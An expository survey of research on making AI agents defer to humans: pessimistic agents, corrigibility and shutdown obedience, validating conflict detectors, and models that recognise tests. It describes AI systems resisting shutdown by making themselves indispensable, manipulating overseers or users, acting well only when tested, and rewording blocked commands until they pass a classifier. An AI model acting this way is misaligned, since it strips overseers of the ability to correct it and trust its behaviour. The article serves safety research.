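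*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a second approach, in which an idealised agent plans pessimistically. The agent considers many possible models of the world and keeps just enough of the most probable ones to cover a share β of its belief, such as 95%. It then chooses the plan whose worst result across those models is best. It hands the decision to a mentor if every plan could turn out worthless, or if the mentor seems likely to do much better.

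Their main safety result concerns any event that has never happened before, such as the deletion of a company's last backup. Alongside the true model of the world, the agent considers a model that is identical except that all rewards stop forever once the event occurs. Until then, both models fit the evidence equally well, so evidence alone can never rule out the gloomier one. If β is high enough to keep it under consideration, any plan that causes the event looks worthless. The chance that the agent never causes the event on its own initiative is at least

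1 − (1 − β)/w

where w is the probability that the agent initially gives the gloomier model. The designers don't have to describe the event or even know that it is bad.

However, the bound requires extreme caution. If w is one in a million, β must be at least 99.999999% for a 99% guarantee, and a β of 95% gives no guarantee. The agent would also avoid good unprecedented events, unless the mentor brought them about.

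Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking falls to zero. They assume that the true model of the world and the mentor's true policy are both among those the agent considers. Including an enormous range of models makes this plausible, but then no computer could carry out the calculation. An approximation that considers fewer models might omit the true model or policy, and the guarantee would no longer hold. They also trust the mentor, and the theorem doesn't restrict the mentor's own actions.

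### Delegating to an agent with different values

Both approaches compare the agent with a mentor who could do the work herself. But people also delegate because the agent knows more or can do more than they can, and they may accept some conflicts in return. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* when such delegation is rational for someone unsure of an agent's beliefs and values.

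They find that a person should be willing to delegate every possible decision only if she would come to share each of the agent's preferences once she knew its beliefs and goals, which amounts to almost perfect alignment. But for a limited set of decisions, they find that an agent with different values can still be the better choice if it is accurate enough about the facts.

In one example, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and Alice can open it or leave it closed. If she always opens it, she averages 2. Bob can look in another box and rule out one of the three amounts. If he decided for her and wanted exactly what she wants, she would average 2.33. But opening the box is worth either 4 more or 3 less to Bob than to Alice, with equal probability. He therefore sometimes opens it when Alice would be better off leaving it closed, or the reverse, and her average falls to 1.92.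 His misalignment lowers her average by slightly more than his information raises it, so she should decide for herself.

In another example the amounts are −400, 25, 100 and 225, and Alice would never open the box, because it is worth −12.5 on average. Large amounts, including large losses, carry less weight with Bob than with her, so he sometimes risks the −400 when she would not. But he can again rule out one amount, and his choices still earn her about 23 on average. She should delegate if he charges less than that. (The paper sets his fee at 50 and still recommends delegation, but it scores Alice and Bob against different payoffs. In plain money she would lose about 27.)

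An agent can also change which decisions arise. Herrmann and colleagues call this its reach. An agent with access to better opportunities may be worth using even if it is poorly aligned, while a perfectly aligned agent may not be worth using if its abilities lead it into more dangerous situations. Their theory assumes that both sides maximise expected utility and update their beliefs by the rules of probability, though they acknowledge that real AI systems may not. The theory's scoring rule covers only choices to accept or reject a gamble. They note that people can learn by trial and error whether to trust an agent, but that this becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

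The same reasoning gives the time an agent must save to make up for the errors in the combined model. Suppose 2.5 conflicts go through in 10,000 actions, and each does as much harm as the time spent on 1,000 reviews. The average loss is then a quarter of a review per action. If a review takes half a minute, the agent is worth using when it saves its user more than about eight seconds per action. If 8.9 conflicts go through, it has to save about 27 seconds. This comparison is useful for a day's lost work, but much less so for a loss from which a company or a society could not recover.

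### Tolerable rates for different stakes

The table assumes that one action in 1,000 is a conflict. For low stakes, the only requirement is that the benefits of deferring outweigh the drawbacks. Each limit in that row is the worst that one rate could be if the others stayed fixed, starting from a 17% miss rate, a 0.4% false-alarm rate and a 90% catch rate. For the other two rows, people also set a limit on how many conflicts may go through. The miss rates in those rows assume perfect reviewers and the catch rates assume a perfect detector, so a real design would need a lower miss rate and a higher catch rate than the table shows. The examples come from the scale Anthropic used to grade harm, except the first, which is slightly more serious than the scratch file at the bottom of that scale.

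| Stakes | Requirement | Highest miss rate | Highest false-alarm rate | Lowest catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: a lost file that takes five minutes to recreate (10 reviews) | Deferring saves more than it costs | 50% | 0.7% | 58% |
| High: deleted rows in a production database (1,000 reviews) | At most one conflict in 10,000 actions goes through | 10% | 75% on cost alone, but far lower if reviewers are to stay attentive | 90% |
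| Irreversible: a leak of a company's entire source code | At most one conflict in a million actions goes through | 0.1% | No limit on cost alone, but reviewers must still stay attentive | 99.9% |

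## Could an AI defer without having to notice the conflict?

The detectors described so far miss far more than 0.1% of conflicts. Designers could try to avoid this problem by making a system accept human correction whatever it believes about its own plan. Such a system stops when someone tells it to, even if it is sure the order is a mistake. In the strictest version, it also asks for approval before every action. A missed conflict then can't stop it from deferring, but a person has to notice the conflict instead.

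### The case for a fixed priority

Soares and colleagues wanted correction to work even when the system has the wrong goal and doesn't know it. Deference that comes from uncertainty can't ensure this, because it ends once the system becomes confident, rightly or wrongly. A fixed rule can help even then. In Carey's example of the programming error, forcing the AI to obey shutdown orders made it worth using again, even though the error remained.

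Developers would have to train a rule like this into an AI, and training is imperfect. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that such a rule can tolerate much more error than a long-term goal can. He is replying to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect current methods to produce AIs with strange, inhuman drives. They expect a superintelligent AI with such drives to create a world almost worthless to people.

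Carlsmith accepts that if an AI optimises extremely hard for a long-term goal, even a small flaw in the goal can be disastrous. But he thinks developers should build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to "go rogue" (for example, to resist shutdown). This refusal concerns the AI's actions, not their outcomes. A person who accepts a ban on lying won't lie today, even if telling the truth will lead them to tell five lies later. Similarly, the AI should obey a shutdown order now, even though it won't be able to follow any instructions afterwards. An AI that tried to maximise the number of instructions it followed over its lifetime would have a reason to resist.

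The rule needs to work only in situations the AI actually meets and in which it could go rogue. Carlsmith compares this to image classifiers, which may be reliable enough to use even though they can be fooled by specially altered pictures that would fool no human. Developers can also reduce the number of dangerous situations by limiting what the AI can do. In his account, an AI that wants some of what power would bring may still not try to seize power if it is content with its other options, averse to the means or worried about failing.

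Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic but wrote for himself, doesn't claim that this solves the problem. People will want some AIs to pursue long-term results, such as making money, and a rule against breaking the law makes that harder. A capable AI may therefore look for a plan that follows the rule as it understands it but is nearly as harmful as the one the rule excludes. If its motivations are strange, people will also find it harder to predict how it will apply the rule in a new situation. Carlsmith calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to refuse power. His argument reduces the number of situations in which an AI's motivations must be right, but he has no proof that training will make them right in those situations.

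### Wrong, malicious or absent people

A system that always accepts correction will accept it even from people who are mistaken or mean harm. Critch and Krueger give the example of a mistaken person who shuts down a city's electrical grid. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) analyse mathematically what it takes for people to keep control of an AI. They acknowledge that users may make harmful requests and that designers must then limit users' control. They suggest that democratic control might be better, but note that a democratic process can also produce inappropriate requests.

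The case for unconditional obedience is much stronger for shutdown orders than for instructions in general. Obeying an order to stop usually does limited harm, even if the order comes from someone malicious, whereas obeying an order to act can do any harm the AI is capable of.

People may also be absent, and an AI that only promises to stop when told to will carry on until somebody checks. Asking before every action solves this but creates far more work for the reviewer. In the terms of the earlier calculations, the AI would have a miss rate of zero and a false-alarm rate of 100%. Over 10,000 actions with ten conflicts, the reviewer would receive 10,000 requests instead of about 48. At half a minute each, they would take 83 hours to review instead of 24 minutes. A reviewer who still caught 90% of conflicts would miss only one of the ten on average. But if the catch rate fell to 5%, as it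 did for Anthropic's testers late in their sessions, the reviewer would miss an average of 9.5.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt show exactly how much of the burden falls on people. Their example is a highly capable chatbot that developers have trained to maximise the time a user spends talking to it. The chatbot can influence whether the user tells it to stop, and it can ignore her by opening a new chat window. To guarantee that a system like this does not harm the user on average, they require three properties:

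- **Obedience:** if the human orders a shutdown, the system shuts down with probability 1, including any other agents it has created.
- **Vigilance:** the human orders a shutdown whenever, given what she knows, letting the system continue has a lower expected value for her than stopping it.
- **Caution:** shutting the system down has an expected value of at least zero.

The proof has two cases. If the human thinks stopping is better, she orders it and the system obeys, so the result is the same as a shutdown. Otherwise, the result is on average at least as good as a shutdown. Overall, the system is therefore worth at least as much as shutting it down, and caution means that shutting it down is worth zero or more.

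Caution is meant to stop a system from avoiding shutdown by making itself indispensable, which it could do while obeying every order. If a hospital's only copy of its records depended on an AI, for instance, even a vigilant manager would hesitate to switch the AI off.

Of the three properties, only vigilance requires a human to notice the problem. Suppose again that a deletion is worth +10 if the user wanted it and −20 if not, that there is a 60% chance she wanted it, and that doing nothing is worth zero. The agent always asks and always obeys. If the reviewer can tell good deletions from bad ones, the average result is worth 6. If she can't, a deletion is worth −2 on average, so a vigilant reviewer refuses every request and the agent achieves nothing. If she approves every good deletion but stops only 13.6% of the bad ones, the average is −0.9, even though the agent is just as obedient and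 cautious as before.

Vigilance is a weaker requirement than spotting every conflict, since it depends on what the human knows. A reviewer who approves a harmful action because she lacks a crucial fact can still count as vigilant. The theorem therefore guarantees a good outcome on average but doesn't rule out disasters.

Carey and Everitt also compare obedience with a design in which the AI stops whenever stopping is better for the human, whether or not she has ordered it to. That design relies on the AI's judgement and needs less supervision. But in their example, a chatbot with this design can work out what the user wants, manipulate her into ordering the opposite and then disobey. She gets what she wanted if the chatbot has understood her, but if she comes to care only about being obeyed, she would be better off without the chatbot. They prove that obedience and human vigilance are together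 necessary and sufficient to keep a system from being worse than a shutdown when people's values change, provided the change doesn't make people less vigilant.

However, they require the system to ensure that the human is vigilant, so it mustn't deceive or threaten her or withhold information to avoid shutdown. To check this directly, the system would need to know when she ought to stop it, which depends on her true values. Carey and Everitt give an algorithm that provably works if the system knows this, but they concede that instructions would then be much less useful. They suggest substitutes that require the system to know less about her values, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of her. Obedience doesn't depend on values, but the system must still understand what shutdown means. Cutting the power to an AI that runs an electricity network may be dangerous, and shutting an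 AI down may achieve little if it has passed its work to other agents.

Even a system with all three properties can manipulate people about matters other than shutdown. It might cure cancer and also manipulate someone into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human would let it continue, because the cure outweighs the manipulation.

Researchers have tried several ways to give an AI a reason to obey. "Utility indifference" compensates the AI for being shut down, so that it neither seeks nor avoids the order, but the AI may still create other agents that won't stop. "Causal indifference" makes the AI prepare for an order without trying to influence whether one comes. This removes the reason to create disobedient agents, but not the need for a reason to keep people properly informed, which the method doesn't provide. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) describes a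 safety layer that counteracts an advanced agent's incentive to resist changes to its goals. Its proofs cover a large set of non-hostile environments, and Holtman warns that hostile forces may be strong enough to break the layer. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses when it would be a good idea to make shutdown the AI's primary goal.

### Five goals, with deference first

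In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University proposes one of the most detailed designs for an AI that defers to humans. An AI trained on a single score that mixes safety with usefulness is not guaranteed to put obedience first when the two conflict. Nayebi instead ranks five separate goals and weights the higher ones so heavily that no gain on the task can make up for a failure of deference, honesty or caution. The weights below are illustrative.

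| Goal | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for proposing an action and waiting, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off | 22 |
| Keeping the off switch usable | 0 if the agent doesn't change the chance that the switch works, down to −1 if it does | 15 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if everything the agent tells the human is true, otherwise −1 | 11 |
| Low impact | 0 if the agent leaves other options as they were, down to −1 if it doesn't | 10 |
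| The task | Between −B and +B; here B = 1 | 1 |

The agent multiplies each score by its weight and maximises the total. If it waits, the worst total it can get is 22 − 11 − 10 − 1 = 0. If it acts without asking, the best it can get is −22 + 11 + 1 = −10. Waiting scores at least 10 points more, whatever the agent believes about the action. By similar sums, telling the truth scores at least 10 points more than lying. If the smallest possible impact penalty is 0.5, avoiding an unnecessary impact scores at least 3 points more than causing it. The weight of 15 doesn't affect these margins, because an agent that waits leaves the switch alone.

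This agent always asks, so it doesn't need to suspect a conflict first. The proof holds regardless of what each side knows or how often the human errs. Garber and colleagues' finding that an AI may have reason not to ask therefore doesn't apply. The agent must still judge what is true and what has a large impact, but it can do this without knowing what people value.

Nayebi also proves that an agent can be corrigible without being useful. Suppose an action is worth −2, a shutdown is worth −1, and the human approves every request. The agent waits, tells the truth and obeys, yet makes people worse off every time. His guarantee of benefit relies on Carey and Everitt's result, which requires a vigilant human.

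### How small must the errors be?

In practice, the agent would have to learn at least some of these scores, and it might not find the plan with the highest total. Let ε_model be the largest error in the learned total over every possible situation, and ε_ctrl the amount by which the agent's plan falls short of the best one. A failure means that the agent acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or has an avoidable impact. For a single decision, Nayebi proves that

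probability of failure ≤ C(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)

where C is the sum of 1 divided by each of the three margins. With margins of 10, 10 and 3, C is 1/10 + 1/10 + 1/3, or about 0.53. To keep the probability of failure below 0.1%, ε_ctrl + 4ε_model must be below about 0.0019. Even with perfect planning, the learned total can be wrong by at most about 0.0005 points in any situation.

The total can range from −59 to +34, so the permitted error is about five millionths of the range. Larger weights don't help if the designers simply multiply all five by ten. The margins grow tenfold, but so does the effect of any mistake in an individual score. (The printed proof measures the planning shortfall by the true total, which already includes the effects of model error. If the learned total is used instead, as seems to be the intention, the 4 can be a 2, which doubles the permitted error to about 0.0009.)

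The paper's abstract describes the goals as learned to a given mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem's bound depends on the worst error. Suppose the agent's truth score is wrong in only one of a million equally common situations, where the agent mistakes a lie for the truth. The mean-squared error is 0.000004, which would look excellent in a test. But in that one situation the score is wrong by 2, which becomes 22 points when multiplied by the weight of 11. The theorem then bounds the probability of failure at 47 at most, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

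Testers can estimate an average error from a random sample, but a limit on the worst error has to cover every situation, including every message the agent could write. The agent's search for high total reward also makes rare errors more likely to matter. If a particular lie counts as true and makes the human more likely to approve a rewarding action, the agent has a reason to tell it, so a situation that was one in a million in the test data may come up every day.

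A weaker condition might be enough, because Nayebi's proof compares the agent's behaviour only with a corrected version of it, such as one in which the agent waits where it would have acted. If the planning shortfall is measured by the learned total, it would be enough to limit the average error over these two kinds of behaviour, rather than the worst error anywhere. Testers could estimate that average by sampling what the trained agent does, provided they can recognise lies and unnecessary impacts themselves. The standard would still be demanding, since an average error of 0.0005 points allows the agent to mistake a lie for the truth in only about one situation in 47,000, even if everything else is perfect.

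The single-decision theorem also gives a condition for the agent to be beneficial on average. Let g be the average value of the task when nothing fails, and B the most harm a failure can do. If the human is vigilant and shutdown does no harm on average, the agent is beneficial as long as its failure rate is at most g/(B + g). With g at 0.5 and B at 1, it could fail a third of the time. The limit is this high only because B is small. If B were 1,000, the limit would drop to 0.05%.

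### More than one decision

An agent that plans ahead may accept a penalty now for a larger gain later, so a guarantee for one decision doesn't necessarily extend to many. Nayebi states a second theorem for agents that take many steps, including agents that create others, provided the new agents inherit the same five goals. In the 2025 preprint, the theorem has conditions that a practical agent could hardly meet. The version published in February 2026 revises several definitions, so it may not have all of these problems. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an agent altered by attackers will ever break the rules.

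The difficulty begins with the discount factor γ, which is the value the agent puts on a point one step from now compared with a point today. Agents that plan far ahead need a γ close to 1. The theorem requires every safety margin to be larger than anything the agent could gain later by failing now:

margin > 2γ/(1 − γ) × (sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by B)

In the example, the weights add up to 59 and the smallest margin is 3, so γ must be below about 0.025. Better weights raise this limit only a little. The low-impact margin is always smaller than the low-impact weight, and the three weights above it must be larger, so the weights add up to more than four times this margin and γ must be below 1/9. Requiring the other two margins to meet the condition as well lowers the limit to 1/11. A point two steps ahead is then worth less than 1% of a point today, so the agent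 barely plans ahead.

The preprint's appendix claims that suitable weights exist for any γ up to 1/3. Its calculation includes the effect of raising the low-impact weight but leaves out the increases this requires in the three higher weights. For larger γ, the appendix suggests capping the reward at each step, but a cap can't help once γ reaches 1/2 because it also limits the safety margins. No margin can exceed the difference between the highest and lowest possible totals for one step, and when γ is 1/2, the possible later gains are already as large as that difference.

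The bound also gets worse quickly as the task gets longer. It multiplies the errors by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² and so on, with one term for each step. For any γ that the theorem allows, this multiplier is above 2.5 billion after ten steps.

Nayebi also models a gradual loss of control with a meter that runs from 0, where people have full control, to 1, where they have none. If no failure occurs, the theorem limits the chance that the meter ever rises above a given level. Over 100 steps, the limit on the chance of rising above 0.9 is 99.6%, which is almost no protection.

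The guarantee of benefit over many steps has a different problem. It requires g, now the lowest expected value of the task in any situation without a failure, to be at least B. But B is the highest value the task can ever have, so g would have to equal B. The agent would then have to achieve the best possible result at every step, and the formula would permit no error.

This last problem looks fixable. The proof compares the agent with an immediate shutdown, and it allows that shutdown could be worth as much as the best result. If designers could assume that shutdown is worth nothing, a positive g would leave some room for error. The limit on γ is harder to remove because it comes from comparing a safety margin at one step with everything the agent might gain afterwards. The theorem as printed doesn't establish that an agent with these five goals would be safe if it plans ahead, though these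 problems don't show that it would misbehave.

### When is human override only a cost?

*The Veto Variable*, published in August 2026, argues that a capable agent that holds its objective as "settled" gains from making people less likely to overrule it. Such an agent thinks that it has the right goal and that it pursues this goal competently, so it sees no way for an override to teach it about the goal or correct its mistakes. The possibility of an override then only lowers its chance of success.

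This can be true even of an agent whose goal is human welfare. It has no reason to kill people, since that would defeat its goal, but it can make an override less likely without hurting anyone. It might become indispensable, for example, or influence the few people who can stop it. In the extreme case, people formally keep a veto but can never use it.

The paper's central calculation concerns those few people. If an agent adds up everyone's welfare equally, manipulating a handful of overseers reduces that total only slightly, even if the overseers suffer badly. Under the paper's assumptions, the agent's concern for welfare deters it only if the share of the population holding the veto is at least as large as the share of its goal that it would recover by manipulating them. If it would recover 1% of the goal, at least 1% of people would have to hold the veto, or about 80 million out of eight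 billion. The calculation assumes that only the overseers are harmed and that fully achieving the agent's goal would count for as much as the whole population's total welfare. The paper gives no evidence for the second assumption, so the figure is only an illustration.

The argument shows that an incentive exists, but not how strong it is or whether an agent would act on it. The paper acknowledges disagreement about how common settled agents are. It also excludes agents that can't rank every pair of outcomes, and one proposal for safe shutdown is to build such agents deliberately. Carlsmith would also question the premise, since he doubts that corrigible agents are best understood as maximising a single consistent measure of outcomes over time.

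Nayebi's agent has a partial defence. It gets its largest reward for waiting, whatever the human then decides, so for a single decision it gains nothing by skipping the question. But it can still choose how to ask. Among the true messages with the least impact, it picks the one with the best expected result for its task. If its task goal is wrong, it therefore has a reason to select true facts that will persuade the reviewer to approve. Nayebi recognises that a truthful message can leave out something crucial, and relies on the low-impact goal to prevent irreversible harm that the human hasn't explicitly approved.

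According to *The Veto Variable*, the incentive can reverse if the agent is uncertain about its objective, under the conditions that the off-switch argument needs. An agent that expects human oversight to be worth keeping also has a reason to protect it, and this reason doesn't shrink when only a few people hold the veto. But an agent with accurate beliefs would value its overseers highly only if they caught a good share of its mistakes, so it would have little reason to value reviewers who approve almost everything.

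## Can detection be validated before deployment?

With a few hundred test cases, a developer can show that a detector misses fewer than 1% of conflicts of a familiar kind. When the harm would be irreversible, the miss rate needs to be 0.1% or less, which takes thousands of cases to show. Either result applies to real use only if the test conflicts resemble the real ones and the model behaves the same way in testing as in deployment.

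### How many conflicts must a test contain?

Suppose a detector misses a share m of conflicts, and each miss is independent of the others. The chance that it catches all n conflicts in a test is (1 − m)ⁿ. A perfect score is convincing only if a detector with an unacceptable miss rate would be unlikely to achieve it. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below m, testers need enough conflicts that

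(1 − m)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − m) ≈ 3/m

| Miss rate to rule out | Conflicts needed, with no misses | Ordinary actions needed if one in 1,000 is a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 29,000 |
| 1% | 299 | About 300,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 3 million |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | About 30 million |

The 10% and 0.1% rows match the earlier limits for a production database and for a leak of a company's source code. Anthropic's set of 52 real cases is large enough for only the first row. Even if the classifier had caught all 52, that would have shown only that its miss rate was below about 5.6%.

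A good detector can easily fail such a test. One that misses 0.5% of conflicts, half the target of 1%, has a 78% chance of missing at least one of the 299. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a miss rate of about 0.035%. Testers can allow one or two misses if they use more cases, since one miss in 473 conflicts or two in 628 also shows a miss rate below 1%. But they have to choose the number of cases in advance, because otherwise a developer could keep adding cases until the result looked good.

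The test cases must also be independent. Suppose testers produce 2,995 conflicts by rewording 30 situations, and the detector's verdict depends on the situation, not the wording. They have then effectively tested only 30 conflicts, which is enough to rule out a miss rate of about 9.5% but not 0.1%.

Testing a detector on invented conflicts is quick. A classifier that takes five seconds per case would process 2,995 of them in about four hours. Testing on natural conflicts takes much longer, because somebody has to find the ones the detector missed. In the earlier example, with one conflict per 1,000 actions, a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false-alarm rate, about one in 5,900 of the actions the detector lets through is a conflict.

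Statisticians who estimate rare events reduce this work by sampling unevenly. A second model could rank the unflagged actions by how suspicious they look. If the top 1% contained 90% of the missed conflicts, people would find about one conflict in every 65 of those actions they read. They would still have to read a random sample of the rest, and give each of those actions more weight in the estimate because it had a smaller chance of selection. Without that sample, the estimate would leave out any conflict that both models missed. In this example, such conflicts make up only one in 58,000 of the remaining actions, so finding one would take far more reading than finding a conflict in the top 1%.

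### Lessons from aircraft software

Engineers faced the same problem when computers began to fly aircraft. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a program that is allowed to fail on at most one ten-hour flight in a billion. On average, it would run for about 10 billion hours before failing, which is about 1.14 million years with one copy under test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. A good estimate of the failure rate would take even longer, because it requires more than one failure.

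Extrapolation doesn't avoid the problem. Engineers who fix bugs one at a time can record how the failure rate falls and project the trend. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

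Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that anyone who sets a numerical safety requirement should also rigorously demonstrate that the software meets it, and observed that developers of the most critical software usually did not do so. Strigini and Fenton (1996), in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, still considered it impossible to soundly demonstrate very high dependability before the software was in operation.

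A detector of conflicts is easier to validate than the flight software. The software handles about ten inputs a second, so even a tiny failure rate per input adds up over a flight. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received only one input a month, and each took a tenth of a second to test, the same reliability could be measured in 16 days. A detector is closer to this slow system because conflicts are rare and testers can run them one after another. A tolerable miss rate of one in 1,000 is also modest by aviation standards. Testers have enough time, but they lack realistic conflicts with correct labels.

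Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that aircraft certification does not rely on testing alone. If engineers know only that a system has run for n hours without failing, it has only about a 50% chance of surviving another n hours. So they also study how the system works and how its makers built it. If this leaves them 95% confident that it contains no faults, n hours without failure justify expecting about 10n more. The remaining danger is the 5% chance of a fault, but a serious fault would probably have caused a failure during the test.

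Bloomfield and Rushby think that engineers cannot yet gain this kind of confidence in machine learning, because the inner workings of a trained system are too opaque. They recommend trusting the AI component as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler guards that engineers can verify. For the branch-cleanup agent, such a guard could be a server setting that blocks the deletion of shared branches. Nobody would then have to measure how often a detector misses those deletions. But a simple guard can't determine whether a user has consented, or whether patients would object to the order of a waiting list. Guards for self-driving cars have the same problem, because they often need AI themselves to detect other vehicles.

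### When real conflicts differ from test conflicts

The sample-size formula assumes that testers draw cases at random from the situations the system will face. Bloomfield and Rushby call this requirement very demanding even for conventional software, because testers need an accurate picture of how people will use the system, a faithful copy of its surroundings and a reliable way to judge each result. Developers of a new agent don't yet know what people will ask it to do, and if they invent conflicts for the tests, they can include only the kinds they think of.

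How much a mismatch matters depends on its form. Sort conflicts into kinds narrow enough that the detector's miss rate within each kind is the same in the test as in use. If no kind makes up a share of real conflicts more than w times its share of the test, then

miss rate in use ≤ w × miss rate in the test

Suppose conflicts that depend on a vague remark by the user make up 2% of the test and 20% of real conflicts, and no other kind is more underrepresented. Then w is 10, and a detector that missed 0.1% of conflicts in the test could miss up to 1% in use. If the developers know the real proportions, they can estimate the miss rate more accurately by reweighting the test results. But if a kind is missing from the test, no value of w is large enough. If even 1% of real conflicts are of new kinds, the detector might miss all of them, and that alone would be ten times the allowed 0.1%.

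Conformal methods are a popular way to turn test results into a guarantee, because they need no assumptions about how the detector works. Suppose the detector gives every action a suspicion score. The developers collect n known conflicts, find the lowest score among them, and flag every future action that scores at least as high. If the next conflict comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to have any rank among all n + 1. The chance that it scores lowest and is not flagged is therefore at most 1/(n + 1). With 999 known conflicts, that is 0.1%.

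This takes only a third as many conflicts as the table requires because it guarantees only the average miss rate over all the sets of 999 conflicts that the developers might have collected. For any one set, there can be a 37% chance that the true miss rate is above 0.1%. To be 95% confident that it isn't, the developers again need 2,995 conflicts. The method doesn't limit false alarms either. If one of the known conflicts looks almost harmless, the threshold drops to its score, and the detector may flag half of all ordinary work.

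A conformal guarantee still holds if conflicts become more or less common, because the threshold depends only on the characteristics of conflicts. It also holds if the mix of conflicts changes in a known way and the developers reweight their cases to match. It fails when new kinds of conflict appear, or when someone searches for actions with low scores. An attacker might do this, and so might an agent that rewords a blocked command until it gets through.

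Some versions adjust the threshold continually, lowering it after each miss and raising it slightly when the detector catches a conflict. They can keep the long-run miss rate near a target even if conflicts change unpredictably. But somebody has to discover and report each miss, and the guarantee covers only the long-run average. Lowering the threshold after a miss does little to repair irreversible harm, such as the loss of a company's last backup.

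Test results may also stop being valid after an update. If developers change the detector, they can rerun the old test cases, but a detector tuned on those cases will look better than it is. An improved detector may also miss cases that the old version caught. The update to auto mode's classifier, for example, made it miss a few attacks that it had previously caught. If developers change the agent instead, the old cases may no longer represent the conflicts it causes. A more capable agent may stop making the mistakes in the test set and start making others that nobody has collected.

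### When the model recognises the test

A driver who slows down only for speed cameras has a perfect record at every camera. A model could similarly defer to people during tests and not in real use. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that no test of behaviour can tell such a model from one that always defers, if three assumptions hold:

- Testers observe behaviour only in a finite set of situations.
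- Models can respond to cues that are more common in tests than in use, or the reverse.
- Some pair of models behaves identically in every tested situation but differently elsewhere.

The proof follows almost directly from the last assumption. If two models behave identically in every test, their results have the same probabilities, and no analysis of the results can tell the models apart. This holds even if neither model can recognise a test. Evaluation awareness matters because it makes such pairs more plausible. A model that has learned to behave well whenever it sees signs of a test will also pass new tests that contain the same signs, so adding more such tests doesn't help.

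Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. In the test layouts, visible guardrails always surround the bridge. The first agent avoids lava everywhere. The second takes the safe path when it sees guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, where guardrails were present only half the time, the first agent failed 0.024% of the time and the second failed 48% of the time.

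He also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to answer "refuse" when its instructions said that it was being evaluated and "comply" when they said that it was deployed. It did so perfectly on new requests, as long as the instructions kept their original wording. When he paraphrased them, it gave the intended answer only 15.9% of the time. Two thirds of its responses were neither "refuse" nor "comply", and all but one of the other 960 were "refuse". The model had learned to react to particular phrases rather than to recognise evaluations in general. This suggests varying the details that might reveal that it is a test and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

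The experiment shows that a model can switch behaviour in this way, though it is weaker evidence that ordinary training would produce such a model. Santos-Grueiro argues that a preference for simple solutions won't prevent this, since standard fine-tuning on about 1,500 examples was enough to produce the switching. But those examples explicitly taught the model to switch, whereas developers normally try to teach the opposite.

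He objects to treating a good test result as proof of how a model behaves everywhere. He doesn't claim that testing is useless, that good behaviour in tests is a sign of deception, or that benchmark results are wrong for the situations they cover. He recommends adding evidence from a model's internal states, which might distinguish two models that behave alike, but he doesn't claim that current tools are good enough for a guarantee.

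The same paper also contains a more hopeful result. A model that can't tell tests from use can't treat them differently, and the less its cues reveal, the smaller the possible difference. One simple form of this idea uses the accuracy of the best possible guess about whether a situation is a test, when tests and real situations are equally common. For any behaviour,

difference in frequency between tests and use ≤ 2 × accuracy − 1

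If nobody could guess better than chance (50%), the difference would be zero. If the best possible accuracy is 100%, the formula sets no limit.

### How well do models recognise tests?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measured this accuracy against records of real work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 would sabotage safety research if they worked as assistants inside an AI company. The team built a simulation of Claude Code that copied its tools and the way it manages information. Another model played the user and made up the results of commands.

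To check how realistic the simulation was, the team took records of its own staff using Claude Code, summarised the tasks and ran them in the simulation. It then showed three Claude models a real record next to a simulated one and asked which was the evaluation. The best model, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance.

The models were much better at recognising the sabotage scenarios. They often noted in their written reasoning that these situations were more sensitive and had higher stakes than the real records. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish awareness that comes from an unrealistic environment, which they had largely removed, from awareness that comes from the task itself, which may be unavoidable. A model would presumably be just as suspicious if it met the same task in real use, so the test would still predict its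 behaviour, but only if the real situation looked no more genuine than the simulated one.

Tests of deferral are also hard to disguise. A request to delete a company's last backup looks like a test because such requests are rare in ordinary work. Mixing conflicts into long sessions of routine tasks would make them less conspicuous, but testers would have to run the agent through many more actions.

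The team also counted how often models brought up the possibility of a test without being asked.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (pre-release) | 12.7% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |

Models that mentioned a test often still treated the situation as real, so a mention doesn't show that the model acted on the suspicion. A model can also suspect a test without writing it down. GPT-5 never mentioned one, but the team couldn't read its full reasoning.

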